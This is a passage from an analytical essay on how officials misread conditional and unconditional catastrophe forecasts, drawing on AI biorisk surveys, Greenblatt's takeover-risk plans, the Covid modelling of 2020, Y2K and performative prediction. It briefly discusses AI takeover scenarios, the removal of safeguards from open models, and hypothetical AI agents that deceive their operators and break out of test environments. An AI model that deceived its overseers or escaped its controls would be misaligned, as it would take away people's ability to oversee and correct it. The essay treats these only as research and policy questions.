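| C | 3% | 2.9% | 0.1 |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

Their median risks match the institute's, so subtracting one from the other gives 0.85 points, but two of the three think the safeguards remove only 0.1 points. To find the median reduction, the institute would have to calculate each expert's reduction first and then take the median. With averages, the order doesn't matter if the same people answer both questions. The fall in Saeri and colleagues' study is therefore the average of the experts' own reductions, although a few very high answers can pull an average up.

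The institute's summary describes the safeguards inconsistently. Its key findings mention only protection against jailbreaking and the screening of DNA orders, but a later passage adds a requirement that the most advanced models be proprietary, which would stop companies from releasing them for anyone to download and modify. This is a much bigger demand, and it could account for much of the benefit, because someone who has downloaded a model can often remove its protections. An official who adopted only the measures in the key findings might get a smaller reduction in risk.

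The question is also ambiguous, because experts had to assume that AI had already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza and then imagine safeguards meant to prevent exactly that. Most experts probably took the assumption to describe what AI could do without safeguards. Any who took it literally would have expected the safeguards to reduce the risk by less.

The comparison is more useful because both forecasts assume the same level of AI ability. Otherwise, the conditional forecasts could misstate a policy's effect, since governments tend to act when AI looks dangerous. The comparison could still be misleading if, for example, governments imposed screening only after someone had nearly caused an epidemic.

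Each such epidemic kills over 100,000 people, so an official can use the estimate to work out how many deaths the safeguards would prevent. If she accepts the 0.85-point reduction, they would prevent at least 850 deaths in 2028 on average. But this assumes that AI would enable half of non-experts to make influenza. If she gives that a 20% chance and thinks the safeguards would do nothing otherwise, the reduction falls to 0.17 points, or at least 170 deaths prevented on average.

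### What happened when a condition came true

The institute also asked about the risk if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which involves fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Under that condition, the median expert's estimate for 2028 rose to 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025.

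A forecaster who put the risk at 0.3% unconditionally and at 1.5% if AI passed the test could not consistently have put the chance of a pass above 20%, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. When she learned that AI had passed, she should have raised her estimate to 1.5%, unless she had also learned something reassuring.

A second panel gave a much lower estimate after the test result was known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that the institute began no earlier than August 2025. The respondents' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the question now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

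This is a reason to doubt that people who say an event would raise their estimate fivefold would raise it that much once it happened. The same doubt applies to forecasts of how much a policy would lower the risk. The comparison is an imperfect test of the earlier forecast, because the panels differed and some respondents may not have known about the o3 result or may have expected safeguards to offset it.

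The second survey was mainly about a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI for biology. In the trial, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use LLMs, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. In the LLM group, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet-only group to complete them.

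Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing these results, 26 lowered their estimates of the risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also estimated what the risk would be if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and found that 25% of the LLM group succeeded but still only 5% of the other group. Their median estimate for that case was 0.7%. Like the 1.5%, this is a capability-conditional estimate. Parry and colleagues don't report estimates with safeguards in place.

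The forecasters disagreed widely, which these medians don't show. In the original survey, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If a forecaster in that range didn't expect AI to become much more useful for making weapons, a reduction of 0.85 percentage points would be most of their estimated risk or more than all of it.

A similar trial could measure the effect of a safeguard directly. Researchers could randomly assign novices to use the same models with protections on or off, and a difference in success between the groups would be evidence of what the protections do. Forecasters would still have to judge how success in the laboratory relates to the risk of an epidemic. The results would also go out of date as AI improved, and the existing trial used models from mid-2025.

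### Levels of effort and policies that follow events

Greenblatt compares overall levels of effort, each of which depends on the amount of political will. Under his Plan D, for example, a small team inside an AI company has limited computing power for reducing the risk. The team concentrates on useful safety research and on preparing for a reasonably safe handover to AI systems. This plan is more concrete than "pragmatic mitigations", but an official would still have to work out which laws would lead a company to follow it.

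Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, but he recommends that people focus on advancing Plans C and D, which involve less political will. That can make sense if Plan A is much harder to bring about. Suppose one campaign raises the chance of an ambitious plan by 0.1 percentage points, and that plan would remove 60 points of risk. The campaign lowers overall risk by 0.06 points. A campaign that raises the chance of a modest plan by 1 percentage point lowers overall risk by 0.2 points, even if that plan would remove only 20 points.

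The forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop where they asked forecasters how likely certain events would be if a policy were adopted, and how likely a policy would be after certain events. The panels were small, so one or two unusual answers could change a result considerably.

Forecasts of what governments would do after an event can help an official interpret forecasts of the risk if a policy is adopted. Suppose forecasters give a serious AI accident a 30% chance. They think a licensing law would have a 70% chance of passing after an accident and a 20% chance without one. Together, these forecasts imply that if the law passes, there is a 60% chance that an accident has happened, twice the original 30%. The increase comes entirely from the forecast that an accident would make the law more likely, but an official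 who saw only the 60% might conclude that licensing causes accidents.

### How precisely the studies specify a policy

| Study | Policy | Outcome | What the estimates show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, with no list of measures | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage or comparable harm by 2030 | Risk in two scenarios, close to an effect but of an unspecified policy |
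| Forecasting Research Institute | Protection against jailbreaking and screening of DNA orders, perhaps also a ban on open models | Epidemic in 2028 that kills over 100,000 | Risk conditional on the safeguards, with AI's ability fixed |
| Parry and colleagues | None | Outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 or causes $1 trillion in damage | Risk conditional on the result of a trial |
| Greenblatt | Five levels of effort | AI takeover | One person's estimate of the risk at each level |

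The biorisk study comes closest to giving an official what she needs to choose a policy. She could write both of its main safeguards into law, and anyone could check later whether they were in force. But the study covers only one kind of catastrophe, and its safeguards might do nothing about an AI system that escapes human control. The MIT study covers far more risks, but an official would have to decide what counts as "pragmatic mitigations" before she could adopt them.

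Making a question more detailed doesn't always help. A question could specify which DNA orders a company must refuse, what the penalties are and who enforces the law, but few experts would know how each detail changes the chance of an epidemic. Saeri and colleagues also worried that a detailed scenario would include assumptions about future policy that experts might reasonably reject. One compromise would be to specify the law and how well companies comply with it, and leave the technical details to a separate group.

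Neither MIT scenario specifies why governments and companies do or don't act, so an expert's two answers may differ for reasons other than the mitigations. The biorisk study removes some of these other reasons by holding AI capabilities constant, but its published figures are still conditional forecasts.

### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

Even if a question is well worded, researchers can check only one of the two forecasts against what happens, the one with the policy or the one without it, depending on whether the policy is adopted. Forecasters have little reason to work hard on an answer they expect no one to check.

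Reciprocal scoring is one way to reward careful answers. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without communicating with each other, and each forecaster earns more the closer her answer is to the other group's median. If she thinks the other group is competent and honest, her best guess at its answer is often her best estimate of the truth.

The incentive fails when Novak thinks the other group is wrong. Suppose she believes the strong response removes 15 percentage points of risk, but expects the other group to say 8. She earns the most by writing 8, even if she knows something they don't. So the method can discourage people from sharing the unusual knowledge that would be most useful to a government.

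Researchers have tried reciprocal scoring on Covid-19 policies, which are hard to assess for the same reason. No country can go through the same spring both with and without a lockdown. If two groups agree on the effect of a lockdown, that is some evidence that their answers aren't arbitrary, but they may share the same mistake. In the institute's biorisk study, both the experts and the generalist forecasters thought AI wouldn't match top virologists on the test until about 2030, although an existing model already could. Under reciprocal scoring, they would have received high scores for agreeing with each other.

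## How officials confuse the two

An official can misuse an estimate even when the adviser has worded it carefully. Suppose she has Hall's estimate of 20% with no new action, estimates of 12% after a modest response and 5% after a strong one, and Novak's all-things-considered estimate of 13%. These numbers are consistent with one another, but she can still draw at least four wrong conclusions from them.

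### Four errors with one set of numbers

Suppose governments respond strongly to Hall's 20% and the world reaches 2050 without a catastrophe. A later official finds the old briefing and calls it a false alarm. She has read the 20% as an unconditional forecast, but Hall meant it only for a world with no new action. Since governments did act, the outcome doesn't show whether he was right. Even without new action, he put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 80%.

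A forecaster who was wrong can also claim that the disaster did not happen because the warning worked. The official should therefore check what Hall expected to happen before the response could have made a difference, and whether it happened.

An official who has only Novak's 13% might mistake it for the risk with no new action, which is 20%. The modest response leaves a risk of 12%, so she would think it removes only 1 percentage point instead of 8, and she might reject it as poor value. She would think the strong response removes 8 points instead of 15. The strong response would therefore seem eight times as effective as the modest one, when it is only about twice as effective.

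She could also subtract a policy's effect from a number that already includes it. Suppose she reads that the modest response removes 8 percentage points, subtracts that from Novak's 13%, and tells her minister that a modest response is enough to bring the risk down to 5%. The modest response would actually leave the risk at 12%, and only the strong response would bring it down to 5%. She should notice the mistake if she does the same sum for the strong response, because she would get minus 2%.

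This error is harder to notice when the reduction in risk is given as a proportion. The strong response removes three quarters of the risk, and taking three quarters off 13% gives 3.25%, which looks reasonable but is too low. An official could easily make the same mistake with published figures by taking Ord's 10% for AI, which already allows for a serious response, and reducing it by the 44% that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous capabilities under pragmatic mitigations. She would get 5.6%, but she would have counted part of the response twice and mixed two very different definitions of catastrophe.

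### A low risk that depends on action

The fourth error is to treat a low unconditional estimate as a reason not to act, when the estimate is low because the forecaster expected action. Suppose astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit the Earth unless someone deflects it. They are 99% sure that governments will launch a mission, and 99% sure that the mission will work if they do. The chance of an impact is then about 2%. A finance minister might decide that this risk is too small to justify an expensive mission and cancel it, which would raise the chance of an impact to 100%.

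The mistake is more obvious with an asteroid than with AI because everyone can see what the asteroid's 2% depends on. An adviser might agree with Novak about how well each response would work but be 95% sure that governments will respond strongly, with a 5% chance that they do nothing new. Her unconditional estimate would be 5.75%. An official who cancelled the strong response because the risk is "under 6%" would raise it to 20%, unless some other response took its place.

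A low unconditional estimate can still be a good reason to do nothing. The forecaster may think that AI is easy to control, that a policy wouldn't help, as Costa does, or that other countries will solve the problem whatever this official does. The official therefore has to ask why the estimate is low, and whether this is partly because the forecaster expects the official's own government to act.

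### England's scenario of 4,000 deaths a day

A well-documented example of a condition getting lost comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 October 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second national lockdown for England. At the same press conference Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed several curves of possible daily deaths over the winter, the highest reaching about 4,000. The UK government's *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference* (2020) labels the chart "England daily deaths if no changes in policy or behaviour" and warns in capitals that the curves are scenarios, not predictions or forecasts.

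People treated the curves as forecasts despite the warning. The BBC's *Covid: Regulator criticises data used to justify lockdown* called the highest curve a forecast and compared it with actual deaths so far. The curve had reached 1,000 deaths a day by the end of October, about four times the actual average.

The scenario assumed no change in policy, and policy did change, but that can account for little of the gap by 31 October. SPI-M-O's *Long term winter scenarios preparatory working analysis* (2020), a paper from the modellers who advised the government, dates the work to between 9 and 19 October. The work left out the three-tier system of local restrictions that began in most of the country on 14 October. But the modellers also explain that infections that have already occurred largely determine what happens over the next three weeks. The curve was therefore probably wrong even on its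 own assumptions, and the BBC's comparison was fair, although it used the wrong word.

The curves were also pessimistic by design. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown*, Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London called them preliminary work for a new "reasonable worst case", which the health service and others use for planning. The modellers assumed that each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others, and typically added about 10% to transmission for the winter. A UK government note on such planning scenarios says they have no likelihood attached. Hall's 20%, by contrast, is his best guess at the risk under one condition. The 4,000 was a bad case under that kind of condition, and the highest of several. The modellers summed up all the curves as a peak of about 2,000 deaths a day in December.

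A viewer on 31 October would also naturally take "no changes in policy" in the chart's title to mean no changes from that day, but the curves assumed no changes from early October, before the tiers. Anyone who compared the curves with the expected results of a lockdown would have credited the lockdown with the effect the tiers were already having. An adviser makes the same mistake by judging a new AI law against a baseline from 2023.

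### The reaction in Parliament

Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, noticed the problem with the baseline. At the committee's hearing on 3 November (*UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2020), he repeatedly asked whether the figures behind the lockdown allowed for the tiers. Vallance said that the government's separate six-week projections did, to the extent that the tiers had already affected the data. Clark asked how many deaths the tiers had prevented in the models. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, was confident that the tiers had slowed the epidemic but couldn't give an exact figure.

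Clark pointed out that positive tests in Liverpool had fallen from about 3,500 a day to 1,900 since the strictest tier came in. Whitty replied that the fall was mainly among younger people, who seldom need hospital treatment.

The MPs had an estimate of what would happen if the government did nothing more, but not of what would happen under the alternatives to a lockdown. Vallance agreed that there was a serious prospect of intensive care running out of room "if nothing is done". This was a strong reason to act, but it couldn't show whether a national lockdown would be better than stricter tiers. Clark said that a prime minister would find such advice hard to refuse. An estimate of AI risk with no new action can put the same pressure on a government without helping it choose a policy.

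The hearing also shows that loose wording doesn't prove someone is confused. Clark called the projections for hospital beds "forecasts", and Vallance referred to "the forecasting from the NHS". But Clark opened by asking about deaths "without the proposed new measures", so he clearly understood the condition.

Scientists don't use the words "projection" and "prediction" consistently either. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "projection" for a result that depends on an assumed scenario and "prediction" for an estimate of what will actually happen. Dennis Bray and Hans von Storch surveyed climate scientists for *"Prediction" or "Projection"?* (2009) and found that a substantial minority didn't follow this usage. An official who sees the word "projection" in a briefing on AI therefore has to ask what assumptions the estimate depends on.

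Other MPs were more concerned about the effect on the public. Research Professional News' *MPs question the chief scientific and medical advisers* reports that Labour's Graham Stringer told Vallance the graph had "frightened a lot of people". ITV News' *Patrick Vallance says daily death models are not intended to 'scare people'* (2020) reports that Vallance replied that he had presented it as a scenario and regretted it if that hadn't come across. Many Conservative MPs called the modelling alarmist.

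The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* criticised the government for publishing the sources for its slides three days late. It also objected that Johnson had referred to the reasonable worst case when nobody outside government could see the data and assumptions behind it. HuffPost UK's *UK Stats Watchdog Criticises Government For Hiding Covid Data* quotes his claim that the virus was spreading "even faster than the reasonable worst case scenario of our scientific advisers". The regulator didn't accuse him of misreading the scenario. But without the assumptions, the public couldn't tell whether the epidemic was unusually severe or the scenario had been too mild.

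The Independent's *Sir Patrick Vallance publicly warned over use of 'reasonable worst-case scenario'* presented this as criticism of the 4,000 figure. The regulator's article doesn't mention that figure, and Ferguson had described the curves behind it as work towards a new worst case, so Johnson was probably referring to an older worst case.

The government then corrected two other charts from the same presentation. It reduced the upper range for deaths and hospital admissions by a third, according to City A.M.'s *Government backtracks on Covid death charts used to justify lockdown*. Theresa May, the former prime minister, had already asked whether ministers were choosing figures to support the policy. The errors were in the six-week projections, not in the curves that reached 4,000, but a reader of the headline could easily think the government had withdrawn the 4,000 figure.

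By 4 November the UK government had put the condition in the same sentence as the result, saying that "if the government does not act" deaths could exceed April's peak. This made the condition hard to miss, but the sentence still didn't specify the date from which the government was assumed not to act.

### How the press repeated the MIT study

The MIT and Queensland study found that, under business as usual, each of 18 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Its abstract states that condition in the same sentence as the finding, but some press coverage soon left it out.

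The University of Queensland, one of the universities behind the study, was the first to leave out the business-as-usual condition. The third paragraph of its 5 June press release, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), paraphrases Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, as saying that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 5 years". The paraphrase also turns 18 separate estimates into one for AI as a whole. Noetel's own words later in the release include both the condition and the 18 risks.

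MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), released two days earlier, states the condition, gives results for both scenarios and warns against combining the risks into a single figure. But it then quotes Neil Thompson, another of the researchers, as worried that experts see "a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes across so many areas". A journalist who used only that quotation would leave out the condition.

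Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens by giving a one in five chance, without stating any condition, that AI acquires dangerous abilities with weapons or does harm that could kill millions of people. Several paragraphs later, the article explains that the figures apply if companies and organisations "stay on the current course". It also wrongly says that mitigations would still leave the chances above 10%, which is true of only three of the five risks it lists. The experts put competitive dynamics and false information at about 7% with mitigations. An official who relied on the article would underestimate how much the experts thought action could achieve.

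Two days later, International Business Times published *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), whose headline continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". In the study, the experts who rated that risk gave it an average probability of 21.5%. The headline turns that probability into a share of scientists, which would allow the other four in five to think AI couldn't develop such capabilities.

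NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the 21.5% without mentioning either scenario. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* leaves the condition out of the main finding, although it later reports that mitigations lowered every risk. By contrast, TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* includes the words "under current trajectories", and PPC Land, a trade site, uses the term "business-as-usual" and gives figures for both scenarios. These four examples don't show how often the press as a whole dropped the condition.

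Even when the condition was kept, its meaning could change. The study's "business as usual" includes existing safety practices, but the Queensland release paraphrases it as "if no action is taken to reduce risk", which could suggest that nobody makes any effort. In Hall's case, that would be the difference between 20% and 40%. "Current trajectories" could instead suggest that safety work keeps growing as it has in recent years, which would probably make the risk lower than if existing practices stayed the same.

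Leaving out the second scenario may do more harm than leaving out the condition. The experts' average for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12% with mitigations, so a reader who sees both figures can tell that the experts thought policy mattered, even if she forgets the name of each scenario. If she sees only "one in five", she learns that AI is dangerous but nothing about what a government could do.

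### Lawmakers and AI probabilities

Clear examples of officials misreading an AI probability are harder to find. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk at the US Capitol. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists thought warnings such as Geoffrey Hinton's were not overstated. It gives Hinton's odds of AI wiping out humanity as 10% to 20%, without explaining what response to the risk he assumed.

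In the article's words, the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the panellists, argued that the risk of civilisational collapse "from unregulated AI development" was probably a lot higher than 20%. The article presents this as a higher estimate than Hinton's, but the two men could agree about everything, as Hall and Novak do. Tegmark seems to assume no regulation, while Hinton may allow for some, and collapse is a broader outcome than extinction. It isn't certain that Tegmark meant "unregulated" as a condition, because the word appears in the reporter's paraphrase and not in the quotation.

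Evan Hubinger's warning in September 2026 reached many more politicians. He had put the chance that AI kills all humans at over 10% "within the next decade", but the CBS News headline omitted the time limit. The Indian Express' *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* describes the response in Washington. Senator Mark Kelly said the capital needed to "wake up", Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. President Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing human extinction. None of the politicians the article quotes repeats the 10% figure, so their remarks don't show how they understood it.

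They didn't need to know Hubinger's assumptions to decide that the subject deserved attention. A 10% chance of everyone dying within a decade would be alarming whether or not he had already allowed for new laws. But the assumptions matter for judging a particular bill, such as the one Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were working on. Klobuchar wanted it to require companies to test their models with government experts. If Hubinger already expected such a law, his 10% is too low a starting point for judging the bill, but it might be about right if he didn't.

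*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't rely on these numbers. A policymaker who acts on a probability has to be able to explain it to the public, and only the forecaster can provide that explanation. One can accept this requirement without accepting the essay's conclusion. A senator who cites "over 10%" in support of a bill should be able to say whether the figure is the risk without the bill, but Hubinger's post doesn't specify this.

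Reporters and press officers have dropped conditions from AI estimates, and journalists treated a Covid scenario as a forecast. Officials plausibly make the same mistakes, because they read the same articles and have little time to look up the original studies. But there seems to be no published study that tests how officials interpret AI risk estimates, and no documented case of a government rejecting an AI policy because it misread such an estimate.

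Researchers could test for this confusion fairly easily by telling one group of officials that the risk is 20% with no new action and 12% with the modest response, and telling another group that it is 13% overall and 12% with that response. All the figures come from the same set of beliefs, so the policy is equally valuable in both cases. If the second group were much less willing to pay for it, they would probably be treating the 13% as the risk with no new action.

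## When a warning changes the risk it describes

Novak's 13% depends partly on how likely she thinks each response is, and publishing the figure can change those probabilities. If ministers believe the figure and decide to act, the risk falls below 13%. A forecast that becomes wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent the harm is a self-defeating warning.

The sociologist Robert Merton is better known for describing the opposite effect. In his example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), a bank is sound until a rumour spreads that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to take out their money, and the bank fails. In a footnote, Merton mentions the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true. He thought this happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

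A rumour that a bank will fail can cause it to fail, and anyone who spread the rumour can then claim to have been right. But an adviser whose warning prevents the harm it describes looks wrong, because the harm never happens.

### When a public forecast can come true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would always change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this doesn't follow. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the 1954 argument.

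If an adviser announces a risk a, the risk after people react is R(a), and the forecast is correct if R(a) = a. On a square graph with the announced risk along the bottom and the resulting risk up the side, both from 0% to 100%, correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left to the top right. The line showing R(a) runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point is still correct after the adviser publishes it.

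Suppose a government will either do nothing new, which leaves a 20% risk, or respond strongly, which leaves 5%. Each percentage point that the adviser announces raises the chance of the strong response by 4 points, until it reaches 100%. For announcements of up to 25%, the resulting risk is then

R(a) = 20% − 0.6a

| Announced risk | Chance of a strong response | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 8% |
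| 8% | 32% | 15.2% |
| 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 25% or more | 100% | 5% |

If the adviser announces a risk of 20%, the actual risk falls to 8%. If she announces 8%, the government worries less and the actual risk is 15.2%. The announced risk matches the actual risk only if she announces 12.5%.

She could find that number by trial and error if the government kept reconsidering. After 15.2% she would announce 10.9%, then 13.5%, and each error would be 60% as large as the one before. This wouldn't work with a more nervous government. Suppose each announced point raises the chance of a strong response by 10 points instead of 4. The forecast that comes true is now 8%, but an adviser who starts at 20% never reaches it. Her announcement makes a strong response certain, so the risk falls to 5%. When she corrects her forecast to 5%, the chance of a strong response drops to 50% and the risk rises to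 12.5%. Announcing 12.5% makes the response certain again, so her forecasts keep alternating between 5% and 12.5%.

The proof of 1954 shows that a correct forecast exists, but the adviser still has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that forecasters would have to know how people react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If ministers privately halve every number the adviser gives them, the forecast that comes true is 15.4% instead of 12.5%. The result is also less general than it first seemed. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

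### A government that acts only above a threshold

Governments often react in steps. Suppose this government ignores any forecast below 10% and responds strongly to any forecast of 10% or more. If the adviser announces 9%, the government does nothing and the risk is 20%. If she announces 10%, or 20%, the government responds and the risk is 5%. No forecast she could announce would match the resulting risk, because the risk drops from 20% to 5% at the threshold and skips the point where the two would be equal.

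But the pair of estimates "20% without action, 5% with it" stays right whatever the government does. The announcement changes the probability of each response, P(r), but not the risk under either response, P(C | do(r)).

This is true only if publication doesn't alter the two conditional risks. A frightening estimate might lead companies to strengthen their safeguards even if the government did nothing, which could lower the 20% to 16%. A report that explained a danger in too much detail might raise both risks by helping someone cause it. The adviser can account for these effects by estimating both risks as they would be after publication, although that requires another guess about how people will react.

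There is also a mathematical way to keep the single number. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always find valid predictions, even when the reaction to them changes abruptly. In the threshold example, she would announce 10% about two thirds of the time and 9.9% otherwise. The risk would be 5% in the first case and 20% in the second, which averages about 10%, so her forecasts would be right on average.

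These forecasts would also be nearly useless. An official would hear roughly 10% every time, but a third of the time a random draw would leave her facing a real risk four times as high as at other times. Perdomo makes the same criticism of his own result, showing that such forecasts can pass every reasonable test of validity and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

### An incentive to exaggerate

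Perdomo's proof belongs to a branch of machine learning that began with *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer may not repay a loan charges her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay. Predictions can also defeat themselves. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service that recommends the fastest route to so many drivers that the route becomes congested.

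Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals a forecaster might have. A forecast is performatively stable if, once it is published, no other forecast would fit the outcomes that follow any better. In the first example, the stable forecast is 12.5%. A forecast is performatively optimal if it scores best for accuracy when each possible forecast is judged on the outcomes it would cause.

The two can differ, which gives an adviser a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the government penalises her by the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her best option is then to announce about 22.7%, which lowers the actual risk to 6.4%. Her forecast is far too high, but her expected penalty is 0.086, compared with 0.109 if she announces 12.5%. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post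 on an AI safety forum, explains that the forecaster gains both from being accurate and from making the outcome more predictable, and the outcome is easier to predict when a catastrophe is less likely.

An adviser might also exaggerate the risk because she wants it to fall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence "steering" and distinguish it from learning about the world as it is. In the example, announcing 25% makes the strong response certain, so an adviser who cared only about preventing the catastrophe would prefer that figure to the forecast that comes true.

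### Report 9 and the first Covid lockdown

A famous warning during the Covid-19 pandemic was conditional. On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and Nedjati-Gilani estimated in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* that an unmitigated epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. The paper, best known as Report 9 from Imperial College London's Covid-19 team, also estimated deaths under several policies.

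| Case | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and people behave as usual | 510,000 |
| Slowing the spread by isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 |
| Suppression with four measures, whenever new intensive-care cases reach 400 a week | 39,000 |

The figure of 250,000 deaths appears in Imperial College London's *COVID-19*, a news summary of the paper, which warned that even this many deaths would overwhelm hospitals. The four suppression measures were isolating cases, quarantining households, distancing for everyone, and closing schools and universities. Report 9 also considered a more infectious virus that would kill 550,000 people with no measures. The same four measures would reduce that to between 12,000 and 48,000, depending on how early they began.

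On the day Report 9 came out, Boris Johnson asked people in Britain to avoid unnecessary contact, and the American government issued guidelines on social distancing. A week later, Johnson ordered a national lockdown. When it published the paper, the UK government wrote that the modelling had "informed policymaking in the UK and other countries". This doesn't prove that Report 9 caused the lockdown, because ministers could also see what was happening in Italian hospitals.

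Over the next two years Britain recorded more than 160,000 Covid deaths and the United States nearly a million. The forecast of 510,000 and 2.2 million deaths applied only if nobody did anything, but some critics compared it with the recorded totals and called it a failure.

A better criticism is that Ferguson and colleagues assumed people wouldn't change their behaviour even if governments took no measures, a scenario they described as unlikely. Their estimate of 510,000 deaths is therefore more like Hall's 40% for a world with no safety effort than his 20% for a world with no new laws. Many people would have stayed at home without an order once hospitals began to fill, so it would be wrong to credit the lockdown with the whole difference between 510,000 and the actual number of deaths.

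Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown in the spring of 2020, provides some evidence on this. That April, Gardner and colleagues adapted the Imperial approach to Sweden in *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity*. Their median estimate was 96,000 deaths under the strategy Sweden was already following. By the start of July, Sweden had recorded about 5,400. A change in government policy doesn't explain the gap, but the forecast probably failed to account for much of what Swedes did voluntarily. Because Sweden did take some measures, its experience doesn't show how many people would have died with none.

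Report 9's assumption about the fatality rate held up better. It assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die, and later estimates by Imperial researchers ranged from about 0.7% for England outside care homes to 1.15% for rich countries in general. Another British modelling study, summarised in SPS's *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases*, projected 350,000 deaths without mitigation and 50,000 under the strictest lockdown. Both studies projected that strong measures would prevent most of the deaths, but both could contain the same mistake about voluntary behaviour.

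The Imperial team later released code that lets others reproduce its tables, and *CovidSim Report 9* records that the code received a certificate from an independent check. The certificate shows that the program produces the published numbers, but not whether they were realistic.

### The millennium bug

Y2K, or the millennium bug, is a harder case to judge. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of failures in banks, power stations and hospitals. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, with some estimates reaching $300 billion or more worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

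The fault was real, and engineers could test the no-action case directly by setting a computer's clock forward. Some faults still got through. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women after the new year, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

People still dispute how much of the money was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it wasn't, because countries and organisations that had prepared little also had few serious problems. This comparison may understate what the repairs achieved. A software company that fixed its product for American banks could send the same fix to customers in countries that had spent almost nothing. Those countries could also concentrate on the faults that others had already found, and many of them depended less on computers.

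Engineers found faults by moving the clock forward, but those tests also don't show how much harm the faults would have done. Staff could have repaired many of them within hours of a failure. For a payroll system, that might have been cheaper than checking every line of code beforehand, but for a system that controls a power station, waiting for a failure would have been reckless. Both sides can therefore be partly right, with the warning justified for some systems and overdone for others.

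### Telling a heeded warning from a mistaken one

Comparing places that acted on a warning with places that didn't can mislead an official who wants to know whether the warning was heeded or mistaken. Sweden shows that people may protect themselves without a policy, and Y2K shows that protection in one place can spread to another. Governments that act also tend to face greater danger in the first place.

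She can also check the warning's early predictions. Report 9's assumption about the death rate, for example, could be checked within months. If an adviser predicts that AI agents will start to deceive their operators, then break out of test environments, then cause a disaster, the first two predictions can be checked even if a policy prevents the disaster.

Ord distinguishes causal changes in a risk, which people's actions bring about, from evidential changes, which come from learning more. An official can use this distinction to work out how much of a fall in an estimate came from each. Suppose Hall says 20% today, the government responds strongly, and in 2032 he puts the remaining risk at 4%. She should ask him what the risk would be if the government had not acted. If he says 16%, then 12 of the 16 points come from the response and 4 from what he has learned since. If he says 5%, the original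 warning was mostly mistaken, and the response removed only 1 point.

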